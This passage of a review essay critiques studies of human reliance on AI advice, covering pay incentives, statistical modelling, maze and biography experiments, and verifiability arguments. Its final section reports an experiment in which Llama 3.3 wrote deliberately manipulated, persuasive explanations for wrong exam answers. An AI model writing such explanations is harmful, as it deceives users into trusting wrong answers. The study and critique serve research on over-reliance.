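Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one carries no penalty, and a person working alone is right 90% of the time but values the effort at 1p. They should accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 73% of the time. If a harder question takes 2p worth of effort and they would still be right 90% of the time, that threshold drops to 57%. Low pay can therefore make people accept more errors on laborious questions, even when they are able to find them. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the bonus in one of their maze experiments to test this kind of trade-off.

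Holstein and colleagues tested payment schemes on 180 people who identified objects in distorted photographs. Participants who earned 6p for every correct answer accepted the AI's answer without trying the task 50.5% of the time. With 3p for a correct answer and another 3p for getting it right by themselves, this fell to 13.0%. Accuracy barely changed, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many people in the bonus group had chosen to solve the task themselves and then entered the AI's answer to collect the money. Paying the bonus only for photographs the AI was unsure about worked better, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on photographs where people usually outperform the AI.

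Higher stakes do not always help people use AI advice well. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that the threat of losing money made people take longer to decide but rely on the AI less appropriately. Researchers seldom explain their choice of payment. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies that used online workers and found that 47 reported both a base payment and a bonus, usually without explaining the amounts.

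Time limits also tend to increase reliance. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) examined AI help with assessing tissue samples and found that agreement with the AI's estimates rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1. Explanations take time to read, and Chen and colleagues' tutors spent about six seconds per item with the verdict alone and ten with written reasons. Under a tight limit, people who see explanations therefore have less time left for the question, which probably matters most on hard items.

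### Who takes part, and in what order

Professionals don't necessarily find a task easier than other people do. In Chen and colleagues' study, trained tutors working alone were 69.6% accurate, compared with 71.4% for online participants. The tutors followed the AI's wrong verdicts less often, but they also rejected more of its right ones and were slightly less accurate across the whole experiment. The groups also differed in other ways, such as average age, which was 22 for the tutors and 39 for the online participants. A difference between professionals and online workers may therefore reflect their attitude to AI more than their knowledge of the task. Comparing their unaided scores helps to judge which is more likely.

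Researchers also have to decide whether the same people should answer both easy and hard items. Using the same people is efficient because each person serves as their own comparison, but what they learn about the AI at one level can affect how they treat it at the other. Using different people for each level avoids this but needs a larger sample. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone both levels in random order and check whether the results also hold in the data from the level each person saw first.

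### Why people and items both need modelling

An analysis that treats every response as independent will make the results look more certain than they are. If one trusting participant accepts all eight of an AI's wrong answers, those responses are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. Similarly, 200 people's responses to a single item, such as the question about Brazil, are closer to one piece of evidence than to 200.

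The usual solution is a model that gives each person and each item its own adjustment. For the probability p that person i accepts the AI's wrong answer to item j, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = b_0 + b_1H_j + b_2E_{ij} + b_3H_jE_{ij} + u_i + v_j.$$

H is 1 for hard items and 0 for easy ones, and E is 1 if the person sees an explanation and 0 if they see only the answer. b₃ is the interaction, measured here on the odds scale. The term u is the person's general readiness to accept answers, and v is how tempting that wrong answer is. In a fuller version, the effect of the explanation can also vary between people and between items.

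*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that this makes sense as long as the researcher could have chosen other items, even if the items used are not a random sample. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment well suited to such a model, with 1,277 people and 678 texts.

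Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis shows how much the choice of questions can matter. The data covered 1,621 people but only 20 LSAT questions, seven of which the AI got wrong. People with AI advice had scored about 4 points higher than the AI alone. When the statistical model allowed for a different choice of questions, the plausible range for that difference ran from 2.1 points lower to 9.9 points higher, so the advantage might not hold for other LSAT questions. The harm from wrong advice was still clear in this analysis because it was larger and appeared on all seven questions.

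More participants would not have solved the problem. As an invented example, say the effect of an explanation varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the AI is wrong on five easy items and five hard ones. Even with unlimited participants, the difference between the average effects at the two levels has a standard error of

$$10 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}.$$

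A study usually has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is nearly 18 points. With 40 items at each difficulty level, that difference would be about 6 points. The biography study had only 14 items in total. Repeating a study with the same items doesn't make up for having too few of them either, and *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new items, often in larger numbers.

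### Planning the sample for an interaction

Detecting an interaction takes a much larger sample than detecting a simple effect. If an explanation raises agreement with wrong answers from 40% to 50%, researchers need about 770 independent responses for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the increase is only half as large at another difficulty level, from 40% to 45%, they need about 12,300 responses for the same chance of detecting the difference between the two increases. The studies in Raees and Papangelis' review had 309 participants on average. Even if each participant answered 20 questions, a study of that size would collect only about 6,200 responses. Those responses would not be independent, and many would be to right answers.

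Anthis and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences of about $0.05 in bids. They tested whether errors on easy diagrams lowered bids more when there were several of them, and found no such interaction. But the standard error for that test was $0.03, compared with $0.01 for the simple comparison between errors on easy and hard diagrams. With a standard error that large, they would have detected a true difference of $0.05 only about half the time, so the result is weak evidence against the interaction.

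Formulas that assume independent responses give a rough first estimate of statistical power. A better method is to simulate the whole experiment many times, with realistic variation between people and items, and count how often the planned analysis finds the interaction. Researchers can estimate that variation from pilot data.

Researchers can also preregister the study by publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. For an experiment on difficulty, the record should include one main measure, the items at each level, the rule for excluding participants, and whether the test of the interaction uses percentage points or odds. Jones and colleagues preregistered the prediction that an assistant that had always been right would be more persuasive than one that had been right half the time. In their first experiment, the prediction held for changes in participants'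 confidence (p = 0.026), but the result was not statistically significant for whether participants came to agree with the assistant (p = 0.086).

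## Two experiments with opposite results: mazes and job biographies

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes and found that explanations helped people reject an AI's wrong answers when the task was hard. Zhang and colleagues used short biographies and found that explanations helped when the task was easy but stopped helping as it got harder. The choice of task could plausibly explain the difference, because anyone can check a path through a maze, whereas highlighted words in a biography help only people who already have an answer in mind. However, the two experiments also differ in several other ways, and their results conflict less than the headline findings suggest.

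### The cost-benefit account

Most earlier studies had found that explanations left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse, and researchers often blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people choose strategically, though not necessarily consciously, between engaging with the task and just accepting the AI's answer. Engaging means either solving the task alone or checking the answer. Accepting takes almost no effort, but people lose out when the AI is wrong. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it cuts the time and effort of checking by enough to make checking the better option.

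The paper states the account in words, but adding checking to a simplified version of Holstein and colleagues' model shows how it works. Suppose a right answer earns g, the AI is right with probability a, solving the task takes effort worth s, and checking the explanation takes effort worth v. Someone who checks and finds an error still has to solve the task. If people who solve or check always end up with the right answer, the expected gains are

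$$\text{accept: } ag, \qquad \text{solve: } g-s, \qquad \text{check: } g-v-(1-a)s.$$

In an invented example, the reward is 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Solving the maze takes 2 cents' worth of effort if it is easy and 20 if it is hard. Checking a highlighted path takes 1 cent's worth on the easy maze and 3 on the hard one, and checking written directions takes 2 and 15.

| | Accept | Solve alone | Check highlighted path | Check written directions |
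|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze | 40 | 48 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| Hard maze | 40 | 30 | 43 | 31 |

On the easy maze, people do better by engaging with the task, whether or not they have an explanation. On the hard maze, a person who sees only the AI's answer does best to accept it. A highlighted path makes the answer easy enough to be worth checking, but written directions take too much work to check.

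The formulas also imply that checking beats accepting only when v is less than (1 − a)(g − s), which shrinks as the task gets harder. If solving the maze took 50 cents' worth of effort, checking would not be worthwhile unless the person was content to guess another exit after finding an error. The benefit of an explanation could therefore rise with difficulty and then fall, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues predict only the rise.

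They use the account to explain why explanations had failed before. Answering a reading-comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the AI's argument for its answer, so the argument saves the reader little work.

Other people's behaviour may matter too. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who choose between solving a task themselves, accepting the AI's answer and verifying it. When simulated users could see others accepting answers unchecked, making verification easier did not reduce the harm on its own. This result comes from the model's assumptions about social influence, not from data on people. The maze experiments could not have detected such an effect because everyone worked alone.

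### The maze experiments

Each maze had one start and four possible exits, and participants had to identify the real one. Easy mazes were 10×10 grids, medium ones 25×25 and hard ones 50×50. Six online workers tried the mazes in advance without help. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard one only if at least one person failed.

The simulated AI gave the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route as a highlighted line. When the answer was wrong, the line went through a wall. Participants first practised, alone and then with the AI, and learned after each maze whether they had been right. They got no feedback in the main part of the experiment.

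The first study had 340 participants. Half did 30 easy and medium mazes, with six wrong AI answers, and the other half did 15 hard mazes, with three wrong answers. Among people who saw only the answer, over-reliance was much higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but on hard mazes it reduced over-reliance by 1.74 in the statistical model's units, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76.

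The paper does not state the units. They are almost certainly log odds, because some interval limits in a later study exceed 150 and so can't be percentages. If so, a fall of 1.74 would divide the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 5.7, enough to reduce over-reliance from 50% to 15%. In an exploratory analysis, people also gave more correct answers on hard mazes when they saw the path.

The second study added 170 people who saw the AI's route as written directions ("left, up, right, up"). They over-relied more than the people with highlighted paths, by 1.63 units on both medium and hard mazes. In an exploratory analysis, they did no better than people who saw only the answer, at any level of difficulty. This is strong evidence that the effort of checking matters, because the directions and the highlighted path describe the same route and differ mainly in how much work they take to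 follow.

The researchers then tried to make the AI's errors more obvious on hard mazes. In one version the line stopped at the wall, and in another it turned blue after crossing the wall. None of the 15 people who saw the blue lines accepted a wrong answer, but with so few people, the result is compatible with up to about 18% of users accepting at least one. The blue line also appeared only when the AI was wrong, and participants had practised with feedback, so they could learn to reject any answer with blue in it. Real systems rarely mark their own errors this way, and software that could detect the illegal step could look for another route instead.

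If people weigh effort against reward, they should also check more when more money is at stake. In the fourth study, 114 people did hard mazes for $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. Over-reliance was 0.93 units lower (0.41 to 1.46) with the larger bonus. The study also repeated the comparison between highlighted paths and bare answers with new participants. The paths reduced over-reliance by 2.47 units (1.72 to 3.36), so their benefit is well supported, at least for hard mazes.

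The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations. Its 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for one that also had an explanation. The lower offer started at 50 credits and was adjusted after each choice, so that after five choices it showed roughly how much pay the person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. Participants could copy the AI's answer under either option, so they seem to have wanted the path for another reason, most likely to check the answer.

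Vasconcelos and colleagues had tested the account twice before, with less success. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia text, with one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard one, and highlights marked the AI's answer. The researchers stopped both studies early because no large effect appeared. They suggest that five paragraphs were too easy to skim, and many participants did describe skimming or searching. That may well be right, but the account's main support comes from a task the researchers chose after another had not shown the effect. They also report that small interface changes, such as adding a progress bar or naming the AI, affected the results of their pilot studies.

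### Whether difficulty changed the effect in the mazes

The paper does not directly test whether highlighted paths helped more on hard mazes than on easy ones. Different people did the hard mazes, and the researchers analysed them in a separate model. They found a clear benefit on hard mazes and no clear benefit on easy ones, but this does not establish that the benefits differ. The interval for easy mazes runs from −1.68 to 2.17, which includes the 1.74 found on hard mazes. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests the benefit was about 1.6 units larger on hard mazes, with an interval from −0.6 to 3.7.

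The easy mazes were also unlikely to show a benefit. The researchers had kept only those that all six pilot workers solved, so there was probably little over-reliance to reduce. The lack of effect fits the cost-benefit account, but it also fits the simpler idea that a highlighted path helps whenever people would otherwise make mistakes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues list making tasks artificially harder as one way designers might reduce over-reliance, though they note it is often not feasible. Their data don't support the idea. On hard mazes, the highlighted path helped compared with a bare answer, but that doesn't mean people with the path accepted fewer errors than they would have on easy mazes.

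### The biography experiment

In the biography experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed 200 people the answers of a simple classifier that used the words in a biography but ignored their order. The classifier was 89% accurate on test data. For 97 participants, the interface highlighted the words that counted most for and against the AI's answer. The other 103 saw only the answer. Each participant judged 19 biographies with the AI's help, including five of the 14 that the AI got wrong.

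In the easiest of the 14 biographies, a woman with a degree in elementary education begins her career at an elementary school, and the AI calls her a professor. One of the hardest describes a doctoral student with a master's in sociology who researches how people form relationships online. The dataset lists him as a psychologist, but the AI again answers "professor".

The researchers expected highlights to make no difference on easy biographies, where people could decide for themselves, and to increase over-reliance on hard ones. Instead, the highlights seemed to help on the easy ones. These are the shares of people who chose the AI's wrong answer, as implied by the study's regressions for an average participant:

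| Difficulty | No AI | AI's answer only | Answer with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3 biographies) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (8) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

Even on the easy biographies, the AI's answer alone misled people who would have been right without it. Adding highlights reduced this effect by about half on the easy biographies but not at all on the hard ones. The share of people who chose the right profession rose from 78% with the answer alone to 86% with highlights on easy biographies, and from 18% to 20% on hard ones.

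In the main statistical test, the effect of highlights on agreement with wrong answers depended on difficulty (p = 0.039). Several things weaken this result. The same test for accuracy was not significant (p = 0.118). The researchers also found no significant difference between the two groups in the rise over the unaided baseline at any level (p = 0.141 for easy biographies, 0.21 for medium and 0.585 for hard). Because both groups had the same baseline, this amounts to comparing them directly, so the highlights had no significant effect within any one level. The gap of eight percentage points on the easy biographies is a difference of roughly nine answers, with about 107 responses per group.

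The analysis also accounted for differences between participants but not between biographies. Because there were only 14 biographies, accounting for both would probably have given a larger p-value.

In the study's model, highlights stop helping at a difficulty score of about 0.5 and do harm above it. Only three biographies scored above that point. The hardest scored 0.611 in the paper's list but 0.66 in its text, well below the maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues say only that explanations "might" increase over-reliance on harder decisions, and their data don't support a stronger claim.

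The optional survey at the end doesn't clearly show how the highlights helped. Among participants who correctly rejected the AI's answer, those who saw highlights said they had considered accepting it slightly more than those who didn't (p = 0.06). We would expect the opposite if the highlights had exposed the AI's mistake. The researchers suggest that the highlights were plausible but still helped people reject wrong answers on easy biographies.

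### Where the two results conflict

The table compares how much highlights reduced the log odds of accepting a wrong answer in the two papers, with 95% intervals. A positive number means less over-reliance. The intervals for the biographies are approximations based on the reported p-values.

| Difficulty | Highlighted path in a maze | Highlighted words in a biography |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 0.57 (−0.19 to 1.33) |
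| Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 0.22 (−0.12 to 0.56) |
| Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | −0.17 (−0.78 to 0.44) |

The two columns are not on exactly the same scale because the statistical models differ, and "hard" means something different in each study. The results do not really conflict on easy items, where each study's interval includes the other's estimate. They clearly disagree only on hard items, so the main thing left to explain is why a highlighted path helped on hard mazes but highlighted words did not help on hard biographies.

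### Fok and Weld's verifiability argument

The most developed answer comes from Fok and Weld, who wrote before the biography experiment but after the one on mazes. They ask when a person with an AI can do better than either would alone. Their argument can be set out in five premises:

1. A person who accepts every AI answer is as accurate as the AI, and one who ignores the AI is as accurate as they would be alone. To beat both, the person has to accept some answers and reject others.
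2. To choose well, the person has to be able to tell whether a particular answer is correct.
3. An explanation helps with this only if it makes checking the answer easier than solving the task from scratch.
4. Checking also requires enough knowledge of the task to recognise a correct solution.
5. Most explanations that researchers have tested report what influenced the AI, which does not establish whether its answer is correct.

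They conclude that explanations will rarely make the combination better than both the person and the AI.

Their main example of an explanation that works is a highlighted path through a maze. They compare it to a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that makes a solution quick to check even when it was slow to find. Finding a way out of a maze may require an exhaustive search, but the effort of checking a proposed path grows only in proportion to its length. The person checking needs to know what counts as a valid path, which nearly everyone does, but not where the exit is.

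A path with no illegal steps proves that the exit can be reached, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that it can't, because another route might exist. In the maze experiments, however, a path through a wall always meant a wrong answer, and participants could learn this from practice with feedback. This gave them a more reliable test for errors than logic alone would.

Highlighted text can also be easy to check. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, they can confirm the answer at a glance. But highlighting positive words in a film review shows only that the reviewer wrote them. So whether readers can verify an explanation depends on the question as well as the format.

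As evidence, Fok and Weld sort 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The evidence would be much stronger if people who had not seen the results had done the sorting, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable when the results were already known.

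The second premise is too strong, and Fok and Weld give a counterexample later in the paper. Experienced photographers know that a camera's automatic exposure often goes wrong in snow, so they override it. They can do this without checking the camera's answer in each case, because they recognise the type of situation. An explanation could similarly help people by showing that a case is of a type the AI handles badly.

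Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) make a similar objection in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They note that software computes an explanation from the AI's input and answer, so a perfect reasoner who already had both would learn nothing new from it. Real people don't extract everything from the information in front of them, and an explanation may help them use more of it, even if it doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

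Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, a task whose explanations Fok and Weld class as unverifiable. Highlighting words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (7 to 13) compared with no explanation. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the beer and book reviews discussed earlier, explanations added almost nothing. Guo and colleagues argue that this was predictable because the explanations contained little information beyond what people had already used.

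These results count against the claim in Fok and Weld's abstract that explanations are useful only to the extent that they allow verification. They do not refute the narrower conclusion about whether a person and an AI together outperform either alone, because explanations can make people more accurate than they would be without them but still less accurate than the AI alone.

### Testing the reconciliation

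Zhang and colleagues use the verifiability argument to explain their results. They suggest that people reading a hard biography are unsure of the answer and have nothing to compare the AI's reasons with, while people reading an easy one know the answer, so they can see that the highlighted words don't support the AI's answer.

An explanation might help only people who already know the answer because the AI can make them doubt it. Seeing the AI's wrong answer without an explanation raised agreement with it on easy biographies from 4% to 21%, so some people who would have been right followed the AI instead. Seeing weak reasons for the AI's answer could restore their confidence in their own. If so, the highlights help people keep using an ability to detect errors that they already had, rather than giving them that ability. People who saw the highlights still did worse on these biographies than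 people with no AI.

The maze data support the part of the reconciliation about checking. Written directions and highlighted paths came with the same mazes and the same errors, and only the explanation that was easy to check helped. The biography experiment tested only one type of explanation, so it has no such comparison. It also can't show whether the people who benefited were those who knew the answer, because no participant judged the same biography both alone and with the AI. The difficulty score measures how much people disagreed in general, not what a particular participant knew.

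At least three other differences could explain why highlights helped on hard mazes but not on hard biographies:

- **The kind of difficulty.** Hard mazes require more work, while hard biographies leave several answers plausible. A verifiable explanation may be impossible when the text does not settle the question, and then it makes little sense to blame the highlights.
- **How visible the errors were.** The AI's path crossed a wall in every wrong answer, whatever the size of the maze. In the biographies, the AI's mistakes became more reasonable as difficulty rose. "Professor" is a bad answer for an elementary school teacher but a sensible one for someone who held that job at Harvard for ten years. People may have accepted more errors on hard biographies because the errors were better, and the highlights gave them little reason to object.
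- **Practice.** People in the maze experiments practised with feedback and could learn both how often the AI erred and what its errors looked like. Participants in the biography experiment received no feedback and never learned the AI's accuracy.

Differences in payment are a less likely explanation. The biography experiment paid only £0.01 per correct answer, which gave participants little reason to check carefully, but the first maze study paid no bonus and still found a benefit.

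A better test would vary the kind of explanation and the kind of difficulty separately. Fok and Weld suggest a maze that would do part of this. Every exit is reachable, and the task is to find the one with the shortest route. Highlighting a path to the AI's chosen exit would prove very little, because another exit might be closer. They predict that this explanation would fail, but that showing the shortest path to every exit would work. If they are right, a single highlighted path would stop helping even though the maze was just as large and took at least as much work to solve. That would be good evidence that being able to check the answer is what matters.

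For biographies, researchers could add a line from an employer's staff page that states the person's job title. This would make the AI's answer easy to check even when the original biography was ambiguous. If people then rejected wrong answers on hard biographies, the problem would have been the highlighted words. But the extra line would also make the question easy, so the decision would not be quite the same. This is probably a general problem with decision difficulty, because evidence good enough to check the answer tends to make the decision easy.

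### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Neither experiment seems to have a direct replication from 2025 or 2026. Raees and Papangelis note that studies of appropriate reliance still often leave out task difficulty, which may partly explain the lack of replications. Some newer studies test parts of the reconciliation between the two results.

In the study of tutors' praise, Chen and colleagues found that highlighted text alone had no significant effect, while highlights with written reasons gave a modest improvement. This fits the idea that highlights are of limited use when they don't show whether the answer is right. But the study did not compare easy and hard items, so we can't tell from it whether highlights work better for people who know the answer.

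*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for checking an AI's answers about a document: the document itself, passages retrieved from it, and an explanation by a language model. Passages and explanations both made checking faster without reducing overall accuracy, but explanations were associated with poorer detection of the AI's errors. Readers can judge the evidence in a passage for themselves, whereas an explanation does more of that judging for them. When the answers were lists or summaries, people with either passages or explanations were somewhat less accurate than people with the whole document. This could mean that short extracts are less useful for checking complex answers, though the paper describes the difference only as numerical.

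*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looks at 122 questions where the AI was unsure, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them much more accurate when its answer was right but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong, so it did little to help them notice errors. Giving people smaller parts of the problem without the AI's answer did not produce the same imbalance. The questions were hard for the AI, but that does not directly measure how hard they were for people.

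The cost-benefit account assumes that checking is sometimes much easier than solving, but people may not feel that it is. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) reports a pilot study in which about 22 people said whether they could solve three kinds of problems and whether they could verify an AI's solution.

| Problems | Could solve alone | Could verify the AI's solution |
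|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 86.4% |
| Difficult | 72.7% | 68.2% |
| Complex | 63.6% | 59.1% |

At every level of difficulty, slightly fewer people felt able to verify an answer than to solve the problem. The gap is a single person for difficult and complex problems, and these are opinions rather than test results. But they give no sign that checking is much easier than solving, as it is in a maze with a highlighted path. Mazes may be unusual in this respect, as Fok and Weld argue.

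Mathematics should be closer to mazes than to job biographies, because a reader can check a derivation line by line. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates to judge AI answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. The difference is well within chance, and there is no sign that the reasoning helped. The students judged the answers well without it, so it may have saved them too little work to matter, as with the path through an easy maze.

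Language models that judged the same answers without first working through the problem improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the derivation. The cost-benefit account would predict this for a judge who finds the problem hard, although a language model is probably a poor proxy for a struggling student. Zhu and colleagues also propose a measure that could help test the reconciliation on people. It divides answers into those a judge assesses correctly without the explanation and those the judge gets wrong, then scores the judge's verdicts on each group with the explanation. If highlighted words help only people who already have the right answer in mind, they should help people keep correct judgements but do little to fix wrong ones, whereas a highlighted path through a maze should help with both.

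## Manipulated explanations from language models on easy and hard questions

A simple classifier produced the highlights in the biography experiment, and nobody had chosen them to persuade. Language models can write arguments designed to make a wrong answer convincing, as GPT-3 did for news headlines. Fan and colleagues compared people's trust in such arguments at three levels of difficulty and reported that people trusted them most on the harder questions.

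### How the experiment worked

The 205 participants came from a US university and an online work platform. Each completed a survey covering 40 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions that researchers use to test language models. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation. For 30 questions the answer was wrong and the explanation manipulated, and for the other 10 the answer was right and the explanation valid. Llama 3.3, an open model that Meta released in December 2024, wrote all the explanations. The manipulated ones varied in their reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and participants tended to trust those that read like neutral expert writing.

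Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and picked a reason for the rating. Sessions averaged about 45 minutes, or roughly a minute per question.

One question is about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI answers "upward movement of the epiglottis" and explains that the epiglottis is like a lid that covers the airway. The comparison is fair, but the epiglottis folds down, not up, and the better option is "constriction of the laryngeal entrance". Someone who half remembers the epiglottis from school may find this explanation more convincing than someone who has never heard of it.

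Fan and colleagues measure the effect of manipulation with a trust gap:

$$\text{trust gap} = \text{mean trust in manipulated explanations} - \text{mean trust in honest explanations}.$$

A negative gap means that people trust the manipulated explanations less, as they should, and a positive gap means that they trust them more. A gap of zero means that the average ratings are the same for both kinds.

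### Trust at each level of difficulty

The paper reports the effect of difficulty as regression coefficients, which must be added to a baseline to get the average ratings. The baseline is 4.73, the mean for manipulated explanations on hard questions. The adjustments are −1.04 for an easy question, +0.07 for a medium one and −0.20 for an honest explanation, with a further +1.49 for an honest explanation on an easy question or +0.29 for an honest explanation on a medium one. The mean for honest explanations on easy questions is therefore 4.73 − 1.04 − 0.20 + 1.49 = 4.98. The coefficients are rounded, so the last digit of each mean could be off by one.

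| Difficulty | Manipulated | Honest | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.80 | 4.89 | −0.09 |
| High | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |

Fan and colleagues cite the coefficient of 1.49 as the difference between honest and manipulated explanations on easy questions, but that difference is 1.29. The 1.49 is the interaction, which measures how much the difference changes between easy and hard questions, from −1.29 to +0.20. The mistake doesn't affect the main finding, since both numbers are large for a 7-point scale.

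Trust in manipulated explanations rises by about 1.1 points between the easy and medium questions and then levels off. The main difference is therefore between easy questions and all the others.

On harder questions, people seem to get worse at telling honest explanations from manipulated ones, rather than more willing to accept whatever the AI says. Trust in honest explanations fell by 0.45 points between the easy and hard questions. Fan and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in themselves on harder questions and defer to the AI, but that alone should have raised trust in honest explanations too.

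The ratings also varied a lot from one response to the next, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an honest explanation would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a manipulated one about 70% of the time on easy questions, 51% on medium ones and 47% on hard ones, where 50% is chance. So even on easy questions, a single rating is a fairly poor guide to whether the explanation was honest.

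### Why the paper reports nearly identical trust

The paper's most prominent finding is that people trusted manipulated explanations almost as much as honest ones, with mean trust ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. Those means include only the ratings that participants attributed to the explanation itself, about 65% of the total. Across all 7,539 ratings, the means are about 4.4 and 4.8, a gap of nearly 0.4.

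| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings (manipulated / honest) | Manipulated | Honest | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% / 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Prior knowledge | 19.9% / 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Trust in AI generally | 14.4% / 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |

Most of the overall gap comes from the ratings in the middle row. Participants chose their reason after they had seen the answer and the explanation, so this doesn't establish that knowledge protects people while reading the explanation does not. Someone who recognised a wrong answer could attribute their rating to knowledge, which removed it from the first row. The first row would then be left with the cases where people had little besides the explanation to go on, so we would expect a small gap there.

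The wording of the options adds to the problem. The option that counted as prior knowledge, "I am confident in the answer, regardless of the explanation," suits a person who agrees with the AI. A person who knew the AI was wrong might have chosen it too, or might have said that the explanation was unconvincing, which would have put a successful detection in the first row. The mean of 4.47 for manipulated explanations in the second row also suggests that many people were confident in a wrong answer.

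Education is also a rough indicator of knowledge. The trust gap was −0.26 for participants who had finished their education at high school and between −0.5 and −0.6 for those with a bachelor's degree or higher. Fan and colleagues interpret the larger gap as greater resistance to manipulation. But people with a high school diploma and people with a bachelor's degree trusted manipulated explanations almost equally, with means of 4.37 and 4.38. Their gaps differ because the graduates were better at recognising honest explanations, or at least more willing to trust them, with a mean of 4.94 compared with 4.63.

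### Differences between subjects

The subject of the question made as much difference as its difficulty:

| Subject | Manipulated | Honest | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
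| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

Fan and colleagues suggest that an authoritative tone works in fact-driven subjects, while people scrutinise the argument in subjects that depend on logic or interpretation. Politics and history do not fit this explanation well, because many history exam questions are about facts. Perhaps American adults know more about politics and history than about anatomy or business, but this is also a guess, because the study did not test people's knowledge of each subject.

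The paper analyses subject and difficulty separately, so their effects may also be confounded. Trust in manipulated explanations averages 4.95 in the first three subjects in the table and 3.86 in the last three. This difference of 1.09 is close to the difference of 1.04 between hard and easy questions. Subject could account for the whole effect of difficulty only if nearly all the hard questions came from the first three subjects and nearly all the easy ones from the last three, which seems unlikely. But if three quarters of the hard questions came from the first three subjects and three quarters of the easy ones from the last three, subject would still account for about half of the effect.

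### Whether harder questions impaired detection

Fan and colleagues conclude that difficulty shapes people's ability to detect manipulation. The experiment measured only trust, though.

Nobody asked participants whether the AI's answer was right. The paper defines the rating as willingness to rely on the answer, but the sample survey question is about trust in the explanation. A participant could like the comparison between the epiglottis and a lid, give the explanation a 5, and still think another option was correct.

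In an analysis of consecutive detections, the researchers counted ratings of 1 to 3 as detection and ratings of 5 to 7 as non-detection, so a person who distrusts everything counts as detecting every manipulation. The next rating averaged 4.1 after a single detection and close to 2 after ten in a row. Fan and colleagues interpret this as trust eroding with repeated exposure. But people who rate everything low are the most likely to give ten low ratings in a row, and their eleventh will probably be low too.

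Fan and colleagues also report the opposite pattern, with trust rising above 5.8 after ten honest explanations in a row. But each participant saw 40 explanations in random order, only ten of them honest, so the chance of all ten appearing in a row was about 1 in 27 million. These were probably runs of high ratings, in which case the same objection applies.

Other results from the study are better evidence that people missed many of the errors. Trust in a manipulated explanation averaged 4.38 if the previous one had also been manipulated and 4.40 if it had been honest, so a wrong answer did not make people warier on the next question. Participants also rated their general trust in AI before and after the survey. By the end, when three quarters of the answers they had seen were wrong, 10.1% had moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral" and 10.9% had moved in the opposite direction. People who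 had noticed 30 wrong answers would be unlikely to react like this, though some may have considered the survey artificial and kept their opinion of AI in general.

A bigger limitation is that no group saw the AI's answers without explanations, and no group worked alone. The gap of −1.29 on easy questions could therefore be due entirely to people rejecting answers they already knew were wrong. If so, the text of the explanations did not help them, and the gap disappeared on harder questions only because fewer people knew the answers.

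Other weaknesses probably matter less for the main contrast:

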